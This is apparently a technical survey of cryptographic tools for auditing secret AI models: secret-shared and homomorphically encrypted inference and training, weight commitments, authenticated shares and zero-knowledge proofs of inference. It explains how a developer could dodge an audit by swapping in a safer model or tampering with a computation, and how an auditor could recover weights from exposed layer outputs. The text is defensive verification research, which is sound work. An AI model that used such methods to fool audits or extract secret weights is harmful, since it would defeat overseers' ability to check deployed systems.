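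The auditor's questions are also at risk. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that if the original weights are public, anyone with the shuffled copy can compare the two and work out the secret order that protects users' prompts. In an audit the weights are not public, but the developer has them and created the shuffle, so it could read the auditor's questions if the cloud company passed them on.

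### Splitting the prompt or encrypting only part of the model

Cascade (2025) divides a prompt's tokens among several machines so that no single machine sees the whole text. The machines compute on unencrypted numbers, which avoids most of the overhead of cryptography, but those that apply the weights need a readable copy of them. Cascade could help an auditor hide questions from the machines' operators when the model is open, but the developer of a secret model would have to trust those operators with the weights. Das and colleagues list Cascade and STIP as "adjacent" to the cryptographic systems in their survey.

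FLUTE reached 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the transformer, which Das and colleagues regard as weaker protection. Before using such a system, the developer and the auditor would need to know which values remain readable, and to whom. Some of these may be harmless to reveal, but anyone who can read the inputs and outputs of a single matrix product can calculate its weights, as the auditor could from unmasked results in a hybrid protocol.

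## Proving that the right model was run

None of the protocols so far stops the developer from entering a safer model than the one it sells. In a semi-honest protocol, the developer could also enter the right weights and tamper with the computation afterwards.

An auditor needs to know that the parties computed the answers correctly, that they used weights the developer had fixed in advance, and that the developer's service runs those same weights. Cryptography can establish the first two, but a proof about the audit does not cover what the developer later runs on its own servers.

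### Committing to the weights

A commitment fixes a secret value without revealing it. The developer can make one with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest. It picks a random number $r$, joins it to the weights $W$, and publishes

$$c=H(r\,\|\,W).$$

Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same digest, so the developer cannot substitute other weights later. The random number prevents people from testing guesses. Without it, anyone who found a leaked copy of the weights could hash it and confirm that it was genuine.

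If two auditors test the model a year apart and both check the weights against the same digest, they know they tested the same model. When the developer changes the weights, it has to publish a new digest, so everyone can see that the old results may no longer apply. An auditor can commit to its questions and answer key in the same way, so it can't change them after seeing the results.

A digest is useful only if someone checks it against the weights used in the protocol. Hashing secret-shared weights is slow because hash functions consist largely of bit operations that require communication between the parties. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) tested this check with SHA-3 on an image classifier with 3.9 million weights. Over a network with an 80-millisecond round trip, the checks for a single image took more than 30 hours.

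Their own method, part of a framework called Arc, treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Take the weights 3, 5 and 2, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

$$g(B)=3B+5B^2+2B^3.$$

The developer commits to this polynomial before the parties pick a random point, say 10. The polynomial's value there is 2,530, or 8 modulo 97. If the developer had entered 3, 5 and 4 into the protocol, the operators would get 4,530, or 68 modulo 97. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so a swap would go undetected for at most three of the 97 possible points. Arc's modulus is about $2^{252}$, which makes the chance of missing a swap negligible even for billions of weights.

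The operators can compute the value without sending messages, because the powers of 10 are public constants. They add a random mask to protect the weights, open the result, and have the developer prove that the committed polynomial and mask give the same value.

For a BERT model with 85 million weights, Arc's checks took up to a few minutes per inference, at least ten times as long as the inference itself. But the operators can keep the checked shares of the weights and reuse them for every question. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, checking Llama-3-8B would take several hours, once per audit.

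### Catching a party that tampers

In the earlier PUMA example, operator 0 computed 6 as its part of the product of 7 and 5. If it sends 7 instead, the product becomes 36, and the other operators don't have the numbers they would need to detect the error.

Authenticated shares expose such changes. The operators generate shares of a random key $\alpha$ that none of them knows. For every secret $x$, they keep shares of a tag, $\alpha x$, along with the shares of $x$. For example, if $\alpha=23$ and $x=7$, the tag is $23 \times 7 = 161$, which is 64 modulo 97. An operator that changes 7 to 8 also has to raise the tag by 23, but because it doesn't know the key, it has only a 1 in 97 chance of guessing that amount. The operators carry out each multiplication on both the values and the tags. Before opening the answer, they check a random combination of all the results.

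Tags are weaker when the modulus is a power of two, as in PUMA. Modulo 64, an operator that adds 32 to $x$ has to change the tag by $32\alpha$, which is either 0 or 32, so a guess is right half the time. Protocols make up for this by using a larger modulus than the values need.

Replicated sharing also lets the operators check a value when they open it. Two of the three operators hold each part, so the third can ask both for the part it lacks and stop if their copies differ. Lycklama and colleagues used a three-party protocol that combines replicated shares with tags. The protocol assumes that at most one operator cheats, so it doesn't protect against two operators colluding.

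Only four of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed are designed to withstand such tampering. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system designed to withstand malicious parties, and *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid one. The survey lists both as tested on text-generating models as well as models like BERT.

The fairest way to measure the overhead of malicious security is to run one system with and without its checks on the same machines. Multiplying both values and tags roughly doubles the work, so adding tags to PUMA would probably raise its time for a later token from 164 seconds to more than five minutes. Lycklama and colleagues did not test audits of their BERT model with malicious security over a slow network, which they considered at the limit of current techniques.

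A malicious party can also stop the computation. Many protocols guarantee only that honest parties will notice cheating and abort, without learning who cheated. A developer that expected a bad result could ruin the audit this way without being identified. Arc therefore requires identifiable abort, which reveals a cheating party. To save time, the parties first run a faster protocol without this feature. If it fails, they restart with a slower one that has it, and the commitments ensure that everyone enters the same data the second time.

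### Proofs of inference

When the developer runs the model alone, no other operators can check its work. It can instead give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that it knows weights which match the published commitment and produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. The proof convinces the auditor that this claim is true without revealing the weights.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that

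$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}18&5\\38&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can multiply both sides by a random vector, such as $(10,3)$. On the left, multiplying the vector by the second matrix gives $(43,66)$, and multiplying that by the first gives $(195,416)$. The right side also gives $(195,416)$. If the developer had claimed 13 instead of 12, the right side would give $(195,419)$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

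The auditor can't check directly that the right model was run, because it can't see the weights. Many proof systems use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a matrix product to a claim about one value of a polynomial that encodes the weights. The developer then proves that this value matches its commitment to the weights. For functions such as softmax, the developer proves that every input and output pair appears in a public table.

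Proofs work on whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers whose rounding can vary with the hardware code and the batch. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines an exact whole-number version of each model, including how it picks tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, this version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

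A more serious problem for an audit is that an ordinary proof of inference exposes the auditor's questions to the developer, even though it hides the weights from the auditor. The developer has to know the prompt because it needs every intermediate value of the run to build the proof.

The parties could build the proof on shares, or the developer could prove that it computed correctly on encrypted numbers, but either proof would add time to methods that are already slow. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover. At that ratio, proving TurboFHE's 94.5-second encrypted prefill would take more than an hour per question, though the ratio for encrypted arithmetic could be quite different.

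Proving only a sample of the answers would take less computation. The auditor could encrypt 30 decoy questions along with its 300 secret ones and reveal the decoys after the developer has returned all the encrypted answers. The developer would then prove which scores the committed weights give for the decoys, and the auditor would compare them with the scores it had decrypted. A developer that had used a very different model throughout would fail on most decoys, while one that had cheated on a tenth of the questions would have about a 4% chance of going undetected. But the comparison has to allow for differences between the encrypted and whole-number versions, so a slightly altered model might pass.

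### How fast proofs have become

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system for proof-based audits that worked on image classifiers and recommender systems. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights and proves that it trained the weights on that data. It can then prove the result of any test the auditor specifies. Checking 1,020 training images for copyright violations cost $108. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it.

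Language models were much harder for general-purpose proof systems. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that one such system, ezkl, took 237 seconds for a model with only 250,000 weights, while the paper's own system took 14 seconds on a laptop. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with just 16 tokens, using 32 processor threads.

zkLLM (2024) handled much larger models by combining sumcheck with special methods for attention and other non-linear functions. It took roughly 15 minutes to prove a run of Llama-2-13B on 2,048 tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). For Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

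The newest systems are faster on larger models. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's account of the system, which Anthropic built and tested on an open model from Meta.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | – | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable, one RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
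| Sable, same GPU | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | – | No |
| FlashProve, one H100 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 16 billion active | 1,024 | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and recommends the current version for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only the model's most likely next token after the given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, and 300 such questions would take about 46 minutes, but the developer would still see them.

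FlashProve's commitment supports at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this kind of limit by checking the committed weights inside each proof, where their values stay hidden. This requires storing about 32 bytes per weight, or nearly 13 TB for a model the size of Maverick.

### Receipts for earlier answers

An auditor may also want to investigate an answer that the model gave months ago. The developer could submit a different model, or the person who complained about the answer could have made it up. Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc for such cases, including ones where the original training and inference were private.

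During training, the data owners commit to their data, and the parties commit to the resulting weights. Everyone signs these commitments to form a training receipt. When a client queries the model, the parties also commit to the question and answer. The client stores a 720-byte receipt for each answer, whatever the size of the model.

To start an audit, the client presents the receipt and enters the question and answer as shares. The model's owner enters the weights, and the data owners enter the training data. The audit computers check all these inputs against the commitments before running the agreed test, which might check whether small changes to the question would have changed the answer. If an input does not match its commitment, the computers can identify which party entered the wrong data.

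Arc requires a proof of training or inference if the original computation was not private. Signatures from the computers that ran it are not enough, because the developer may have controlled all of them. A chatbot that runs on ordinary servers would therefore need a proof for every answer that someone might later want to audit.

### From the committed model to the deployed one

To link the audit to the public service, the auditor needs evidence from live traffic. It could send requests through ordinary customer accounts and ask for proofs that the answers came from the committed weights. The developer must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check, or it could use the audited model only for those. To prevent this, the developer could return with every answer a signed digest of the prompt, the answer, the random seed and the model's commitment, and the auditor would then choose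 which answers to check.

If another model handled 1% of the auditor's requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19, although a secret model would need proofs that also hide the weights. Proving every answer would multiply the service's computing costs by more than 40, but proving one in a thousand would add 4 to 5%.

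*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster spot check. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along one path through the network, which the client checks in 12.4 milliseconds. The check provides weaker evidence than a full proof and relies on an assumption about how well such samples distinguish honest runs from dishonest ones. The revealed values could also leak information about secret weights.

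Even a full proof covers only what is in the statement being proved. Besides the model, a service has hidden instructions, filters and sometimes tools, any of which can change how safely it behaves. The developer could also commit to the instructions and filters, and the proof would then have to cover them. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts answers that the server has cut short.

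The auditor also can't sample traffic it doesn't know about. A developer might use a more capable model internally, or offer one to selected customers, without issuing any signed digests. Finding such a model would require access to the developer's servers and records, which embedded evaluators might have.

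## Training a whole model under encryption or on shares

An auditor may want to train the developer's model as well as query it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and takes more arithmetic than a forward pass. The harder problem for a private protocol is that the new weights depend on secret data from both the auditor and the developer.

### One training step

Training starts with a forward pass on an example whose correct answer the auditor knows. A loss function measures how far the output is from that answer. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number. For a layer that computes $Y=XW$, let $dY$ be the gradient for its output. Then

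$$dX=dY\,W^\top,\qquad dW=X^\top dY,\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,dW.$$

The layer below needs $dX$ to continue the process, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Take

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.25&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $Y=(1,0)$. If the correct output is $(0,1)$ and the loss is half the squared error, $dY$ is the difference, $(1,-1)$. This gives $dX=(-0.5,\,0.75)$ and

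$$dW=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the new weights are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.1\\0.05&-0.3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the output becomes $(0.5,0.5)$, which halves the error.

### What training adds to a forward pass

Each weight matrix now takes part in three products of the same size instead of one. The parties must also store each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, because $dW$ depends on $X$. Llama-3-8B produces about 65,000 activation values per token in each layer. Under CKKS, the activations for a 128-token example would fill about 8,200 ciphertexts, or up to 200 GB. The parties could recompute some activations instead of storing them, but that means repeating part of the forward pass.

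Training also needs finer precision, because a single update may be very small. Keller and Sun (2022), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers on shares with 16 fraction bits, but training diverged with 8. They also found that random rounding worked better than rounding to the nearest value. If an update is a quarter of the smallest step the format allows, rounding to the nearest value always discards it. Random rounding applies a whole step a quarter of the time, so the average change is correct. Language models need even finer precision, because fine-tuning often changes a weight by around 0.00001 per update, while the smallest step with SIGMA's 12 fraction bits is 0.00024.

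The optimiser, the rule for applying gradients, can add even more work. The formula above is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needs only multiplication and subtraction. Language models usually train with Adam, which keeps running averages $m$ of each weight's gradient and $v$ of its square. In Keller and Sun's version, the update is

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}},$$

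where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Standard Adam adds $\varepsilon$ after taking the square root. Moving it inside lets the parties compute one inverse square root instead of a root and a division. Keller and Sun put both division and the inverse square root at roughly 100 times the cost of an integer multiplication.

Adam needs an inverse square root for every weight. A forward pass of Llama-2-7B on 128 tokens takes 8,192 inverse square roots, but one Adam update would take about 800,000 times as many. Larger batches help because the parties update the weights only once per batch. Under CKKS, a polynomial for the inverse square root would also have to cover a very wide interval, because $v$ can vary over many orders of magnitude.

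### Why the developer can no longer read its own model

In the developer-hosted arrangement, the first forward pass is the same as in an ordinary encrypted test. But $dW$ depends on the auditor's example, so it is encrypted under the auditor's key, and subtracting it from $W$ gives encrypted weights.

The auditor cannot decrypt the new weights for the developer without risking revealing its own inputs. In the small example, the first column of $dW$ is $(1,2)$, exactly the auditor's input. A developer that compared the weights before and after the update could read that input off, apart from its scale. In a real batch, $dW$ adds up contributions from many tokens, which makes the inputs harder to recover but doesn't guarantee that they stay hidden. The embedding table reveals more, because its gradient is zero in every row except those for tokens in the batch, so the developer could list the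 words the auditor used.

The auditor can't keep the decrypted weights either, since they are almost the same as the developer's originals. From the second update on, both parties have to compute with weights that neither may read, and every multiplication by a changed matrix combines two encrypted values. The developer can no longer use the faster multiplication with only one encrypted value that Themis and TurboFHE rely on, or Cerium's method of compressing encoded weights. The parties also have to split the decryption key, as in an auditor-hosted test.

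We can try to save the cheap multiplication by writing the new weights as $W_0+\Delta$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\Delta$ is the accumulated change:

$$X(W_0+\Delta)=XW_0+X\Delta.$$

The developer can still compute $XW_0$ with unencrypted weights. But in full fine-tuning, $\Delta$ has as many entries as $W_0$, so computing $X\Delta$ takes as much work as multiplying by a fully encrypted matrix. LoRA adapters avoid this by restricting $\Delta$ to the product of two small matrices.

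How much work weight updates add depends on the protocol. PUMA's three operators already hold the weights as shares, so multiplying by them takes no more work after an update than before. Parties that use Beaver triples normally mask the weights once and reuse the masked weights for every question, but in training they have to mask and open all the weights again after each update. In a hybrid protocol such as BumbleBee, the developer holds the whole weights at first, but after an update both parties hold shares of them, so each product needs two encrypted cross terms instead of one.

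### Training on shares

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) described the first private system for training neural networks. Two servers trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 118,000 weights, on 60,000 MNIST images. After 15 passes over the data, the network reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary version with softmax. The online phase took 71 minutes, but Mohassel and Zhang estimated that preparing the triples would take about 80 hours. Letting the data owners prepare the triples cut this to about four hours, but a data owner could then collude with one server to uncover the model during training.

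These times are for machines in the same data-centre region. With machines on the east and west coasts of the United States, one forward and backward pass took 30.5 seconds online, plus about 2,200 seconds of preparation. At roughly 7,000 passes, preparation alone would take almost six months.

Keller and Sun trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, using three operators, of whom at most one may be dishonest, and reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. Training took 3.6 hours and about 19 TB of communication. Ordinary training of the same network was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate. They also trained a version of AlexNet, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ten passes through the data with SGD would take about 4.5 hours and 7.7 TB of communication. Adam would take 6.8 hours and 33 TB, and was no more accurate.

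Some of these figures come from emulation or estimates rather than complete secure runs. Keller and Sun obtained the AlexNet accuracy, 64.9%, from an emulator that does the same arithmetic without the cryptography. For LeNet with only two operators, they timed ten batches and estimated 2.3 days and 52 TB for each pass over the data, compared with under nine minutes for three operators. A three-operator protocol that withstands a malicious operator took an estimated 83 minutes per pass.

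Keller and Sun learned from the researchers behind two earlier systems that their published accuracy figures did not reflect the secure computation. This matters because approximation errors that might do little harm in one forward pass can build up when training repeats them thousands of times. When Keller and Sun trained LeNet with CrypTen, accuracy reached 96.7% before training diverged. They suspect the cause is CrypTen's exponential function, which uses the repeated squaring described earlier. With rounding after every step, it computes $e^{-4}$ as 0.01803 instead of 0.01832, an error of under 2%.

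Orca (2023) brought function secret sharing, the technique behind SIGMA's keys, to training on GPUs. Each key can be used only once, so training needs a lot of key material. The parties need new keys for every example, and more to truncate every entry of $dW$ at each update. If each truncation used only 725 bytes of key, as SIGMA's equality test does, one update to Llama-2-7B would need nearly 5 TB of keys.

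### Showing the developer the gradients

The developer can keep its weights unencrypted if the auditor agrees to reveal $dW$. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a two-party protocol that needs no outside helper. The parties compute shares of $X^\top dY$ much as BumbleBee multiplies two shared matrices. The auditor then sends its share to the developer, which adds its own to get $dW$.

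Pencil multiplies encrypted values only by unencrypted ones, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted values. Liu and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST in under five hours. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 in under eight hours, and report almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. They describe the ResNet-50 run as transfer learning, which usually leaves most of a network unchanged, so the number of weights trained may be much smaller than 23 million.

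The auditor can add random noise to its share of each gradient before sending it, which limits what the developer can infer about any single example. More noise gives better protection but makes training less effective. For the pathogen questions, the noise would need to hide the subject of the whole dataset, which is harder than hiding one example.

Pencil also carries risks for the developer. It shows the data owner the model's outputs on its training data. For a language model, these would be full lists of scores, from which the auditor could recover the final weight matrix. Pencil's fastest version also reuses a fixed set of masks throughout training. Once the parties have masked more values than there are masks, some combination of the masked values cancels the masks and exposes a combination of the secrets. That combination could be revealing because successive versions of the weights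 are nearly identical. Liu and colleagues report that Pencil resisted the attacks they tried, including some designed for it, but this is weaker evidence than a proof that each mask hides its value perfectly.

### Training under homomorphic encryption

A server can train a network under CKKS without exchanging messages with the key holder, but it has to bootstrap the weights as well as the activations. *ReBoot* (2025) describes such a system, which can divide a network into blocks with separate losses so that gradients do not have to pass through the whole network.

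*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a network with about 6,800 weights on 4,800 MNIST images, each reduced to 196 pixels. Ten passes over the images took 49 minutes on one RTX 4090. Accuracy was 90.35%, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. The data, labels, weights and gradients were all encrypted, but under a single key whose owner also supplied the initial model. An audit would have to split that key between parties.

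The backward pass needs $W^\top$, which takes no cryptographic work to prepare when the weights are unencrypted. When they are encrypted, Mihara builds each diagonal of $W^\top$ by rotating a diagonal of $W$. For example, the 4-by-4 matrix used earlier to explain the diagonal method has the diagonal $(1,2,2,1)$, and shifting it one place to the right gives $(1,1,2,2)$, a diagonal of $W^\top$. The rotations use no levels, but each one requires a key switch.

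Bootstrapping probably took most of the 49 minutes. Mihara measured 0.473 seconds per bootstrap, and the same training on an ordinary processor used 4,000 bootstraps, which would account for nearly two-thirds of that time. Cerium's bootstrap takes 0.0195 seconds on an H100, so better software and hardware could make such training much faster.

| System | Who computes | Weights | Task | Time | Accuracy |
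|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohassel and Zhang | Two servers | 118,000 | MNIST | 82 hours, mostly estimated preparation | 93.4% |
| Keller and Sun | Three operators | About 0.4 million | MNIST | 3.6 hours | 99.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two parties; one sees the gradients | 23 million, perhaps mostly unchanged | CIFAR-10 | Under 8 hours | Close to ordinary training |
| Mihara | One server, on encrypted data | 6,800 | Reduced MNIST | 49 minutes | 90.35% |

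All of these networks are image classifiers. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* comes closer to an audit, but it trains only small matrices added to a modified BERT. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a whole transformer on shares or under encryption. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) measure only inference on image classifiers. They treat this as a step towards training because both need to process batches efficiently.

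### An estimate for eight billion weights

Since there is no measured run to scale up, we can start from TurboFHE's forward pass of 94.5 seconds for Llama-3-8B on one H100. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 training examples of 128 tokens each and trains on them once, in batches of 32. The estimate assumes that:

- a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass, because they need three times as many matrix products;
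- eight H100s can each process a separate example without running out of memory;
- multiplying by encrypted weights takes no longer than multiplying by unencrypted ones;
- the parties use SGD and leave the embedding table and the final matrix unchanged.

Each example then takes 284 seconds on one GPU, and all 1,000 take about ten hours on eight. The seven billion weights in the layers fill about 213,000 ciphertexts. Bootstrapping them all at Cerium's speed would take nearly nine minutes per update on eight GPUs, or 4.6 hours for 32 updates. Mihara halved the number of bootstraps in one test by bootstrapping the weights only when they ran out of levels, so the whole run might take 12 to 14 hours. At Cerium's unencrypted baseline of 0.03 seconds per pass, the same training would take about 11 seconds.

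With current software, this estimate is a lower bound, because TurboFHE's time leaves out the extra work of multiplying encrypted matrices. With Park's method, those products would take about 30 hours for one batch on a single processor thread, and nearly 1,000 hours for all 32 batches. A GPU version could be much faster. The factor of three is also approximate, since some non-linear steps take less work in the backward pass, but this is likely to matter far less than the omitted products.

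Memory is another obstacle. At full size, the encrypted weights would take up about 5 TB and each example's stored activations up to 200 GB, while eight H100s have 640 GB in total. Adam would need to store two more encrypted numbers for every weight and compute the inverse square roots.

SIGMA's figures imply a longer run, though on only two GPUs. Tripling its 261 seconds per forward pass, which includes key preparation, gives about nine days for the same 1,000 examples on Llama-2-7B. The forward passes alone would use 255 TB of keys.

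The auditor would probably need more than one run, because a poor learning rate can make training fail. In ordinary training, engineers watch the loss and stop a bad run early. Here the loss is secret too, so the parties would have to agree to reveal it at intervals or risk learning only after the last update that the run had failed.

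## Fine-tuning with small adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the secret change to each weight matrix to the product of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$y=Wx+BAx.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ fixed. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns. Training then changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original.

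A rank-1 adapter for a 2-by-2 matrix shows the arithmetic:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}4\\6\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The frozen part gives $Wx=(18,38)$. Since $Ax=4$, the adapter adds $(2,-4)$, and the output is $(20,34)$.

### What an adapter saves

In a developer-hosted run, $W$ stays unencrypted, and only the products with $A$ and $B$ combine two encrypted values. These products are small as long as the developer computes $Ax$ first and never computes $BA$.

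Adapters also make updating the weights far less work. Rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-3-8B contain about 3.4 million numbers, which fill 104 ciphertexts instead of the 213,000 needed for all the layers' weights. At Cerium's speed, bootstrapping these ciphertexts takes about two seconds on one GPU, compared with nearly nine minutes on eight GPUs for full fine-tuning. Adam computes 3.4 million inverse square roots instead of seven billion.

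The rest of the computation shrinks much less. Training an adapter in the first layer requires backpropagation through every later layer, including softmax, SiLU and normalisation. Each frozen matrix takes part in two large products instead of three, because the parties skip the gradient for the matrix itself but still compute the gradient for its input. Placing adapters only in the last few layers shortens the backward pass, but every example still needs a full forward pass.

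Federated systems such as *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) do not help an auditor here, because each client trains on a readable copy of the model and encrypts only part of the updates it sends.

### Training an encrypted adapter

*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* uses the developer-hosted arrangement. The server holds the frozen weights unencrypted, while the training data, adapters and gradients stay encrypted under the client's key. The model is a BERT-style network with only two layers. It represents each token with 768 numbers and has rank-2 adapters on its query, key and value matrices.

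One 128-token example took 61 seconds on an RTX 4090, compared with 424 seconds for full fine-tuning with softmax. Most of the saving came from the optimiser, which took 10 seconds instead of 253. The team also replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which scores a query $q_i$ against a key $k_j$ as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of a token's vector. The exponent is never positive and the scores in a row do not have to add up to one, so the server needs neither a maximum nor a division. This cut the time for the attention scores from 9.0 to 1.4 seconds. But an auditor who wanted to fine-tune a deployed model would be training a different one, since the deployed model uses softmax.

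These were complete encrypted training runs, not timings of a single step. On eight GPUs, one pass through MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, took 7.1 hours, and the team made five passes. One pass through QNLI, a much larger set of questions and passages, took 202 hours. The average score over six tasks was 0.662 with encryption and 0.677 for the same method without it. Full fine-tuning with softmax scored 0.707. The unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs, so the comparison slightly understates the encrypted results. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* does not address weight stealing, so a developer would still have to limit how much the model's answers reveal about the weights.

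Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Felid*, trained a model of the same design. They interleave the numbers from a whole batch in each ciphertext and compute the activation functions as part of bootstrapping. A batch of 16 examples took 651 seconds on one H200, or 41 seconds per example. They report an eightfold speed-up over their own reimplementation of the earlier method, which took 327 seconds per example on the H200. But the published time for the original code was 61 seconds per example on a consumer graphics card, so the gain over that is only about 1.5-fold, on a more powerful GPU. Encryption again did little harm to accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the average over three tasks was 0.746 with encryption and 0.750 without.

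### When the auditor can read each layer's output

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) at the encryption company Zama fine-tuned a much larger model that generates text. They used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about one billion weights.

The data owner keeps the training data and the adapter on its own machine. For each weight matrix $W$, it encrypts the input $x$ and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by $W$ and returns the encrypted result. The data owner decrypts $Wx$, adds $BAx$, and applies any non-linear function to the unencrypted result. The backward pass works the same way. The server needs no bootstrapping or polynomial approximations, because the data owner decrypts and re-encrypts the values at every layer.

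One encrypted training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training for five steps and found almost identical losses. Their longer runs, of 2,500 steps on maths problems, simulated the encrypted version's 8-bit rounding without encryption. Perplexity was 1.239 with the best rounding method, 33.4 with a cruder one and 1.238 with ordinary training. At the measured speed, 2,500 encrypted steps would take 100 days, though several servers could divide the work.

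The protocol assumes that everyone already has $W$. With secret weights, it would give them away, because the auditor decrypts $Wx$ and knows $x$. Suppose the auditor sends the inputs $(4,6)$ and $(1,2)$ to the 2-by-2 matrix from the earlier example and gets back $(18,38)$ and $(5,12)$. If the first row of $W$ is $(a,b)$, then

$$4a+6b=18,\qquad a+2b=5.$$

The second equation gives $a=5-2b$. Substituting this into the first gives $b=1$ and $a=3$. The second row follows in the same way from 38 and 12:

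$$4c+6d=38,\qquad c+2d=12,$$

so $c=2$ and $d=5$.

Most matrices in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 columns, and the widest have 8,192. With one independent input needed per column, 16 examples of 128 tokens could be enough for most matrices and 64 for the rest. Rounding and encryption errors would make the equations less accurate, but the auditor could reduce this effect by using more examples. The auditor would not have to break the protocol, and a normal training run would supply more than enough inputs.

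Masking $Wx$, as BumbleBee does, would prevent this, but the auditor could then no longer compute softmax or SiLU by itself. The parties would need a two-party protocol for every non-linear function and its derivative, which this design avoids.

Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, propose a different defence for a company that adds a secret adapter to a public model. They transform the adapter's matrices and argue that extracting them is then as hard as the learning with errors problem. Their system takes 1.61 seconds per token with ChatGLM2-6B, but it is this fast only because the client runs the public model on its own machine. Exact outputs would let the client work out a matrix however the company computed them, so any such defence has to rely on errors that the client cannot remove by averaging.

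Other shortcuts also depend on public weights. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes fine-tuning only the final layers, so that the client can run the earlier ones unprotected. If the company fine-tunes a quarter of the layers, the cryptographic overhead falls by three-quarters. If the base model were secret too, the parties would have to protect every layer.

### Training adapters and prompts on shares

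In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the forward pass, the backward pass and the Adam optimizer on secret shares held by two parties. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a BERT-like model with about 355 million weights, using rank-4 adapters in the last eight of its 24 layers and only 16 training examples per class.

For SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, 150 training steps took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and required 3.9 TB of communication per party. With a 40-millisecond round trip and less bandwidth, the same run would take 28 hours. These figures exclude the work of a trusted dealer, who prepares random material. Accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 86.7% for the same training without cryptography. On longer Yelp reviews, it was 90.3%, compared with 92.0%.

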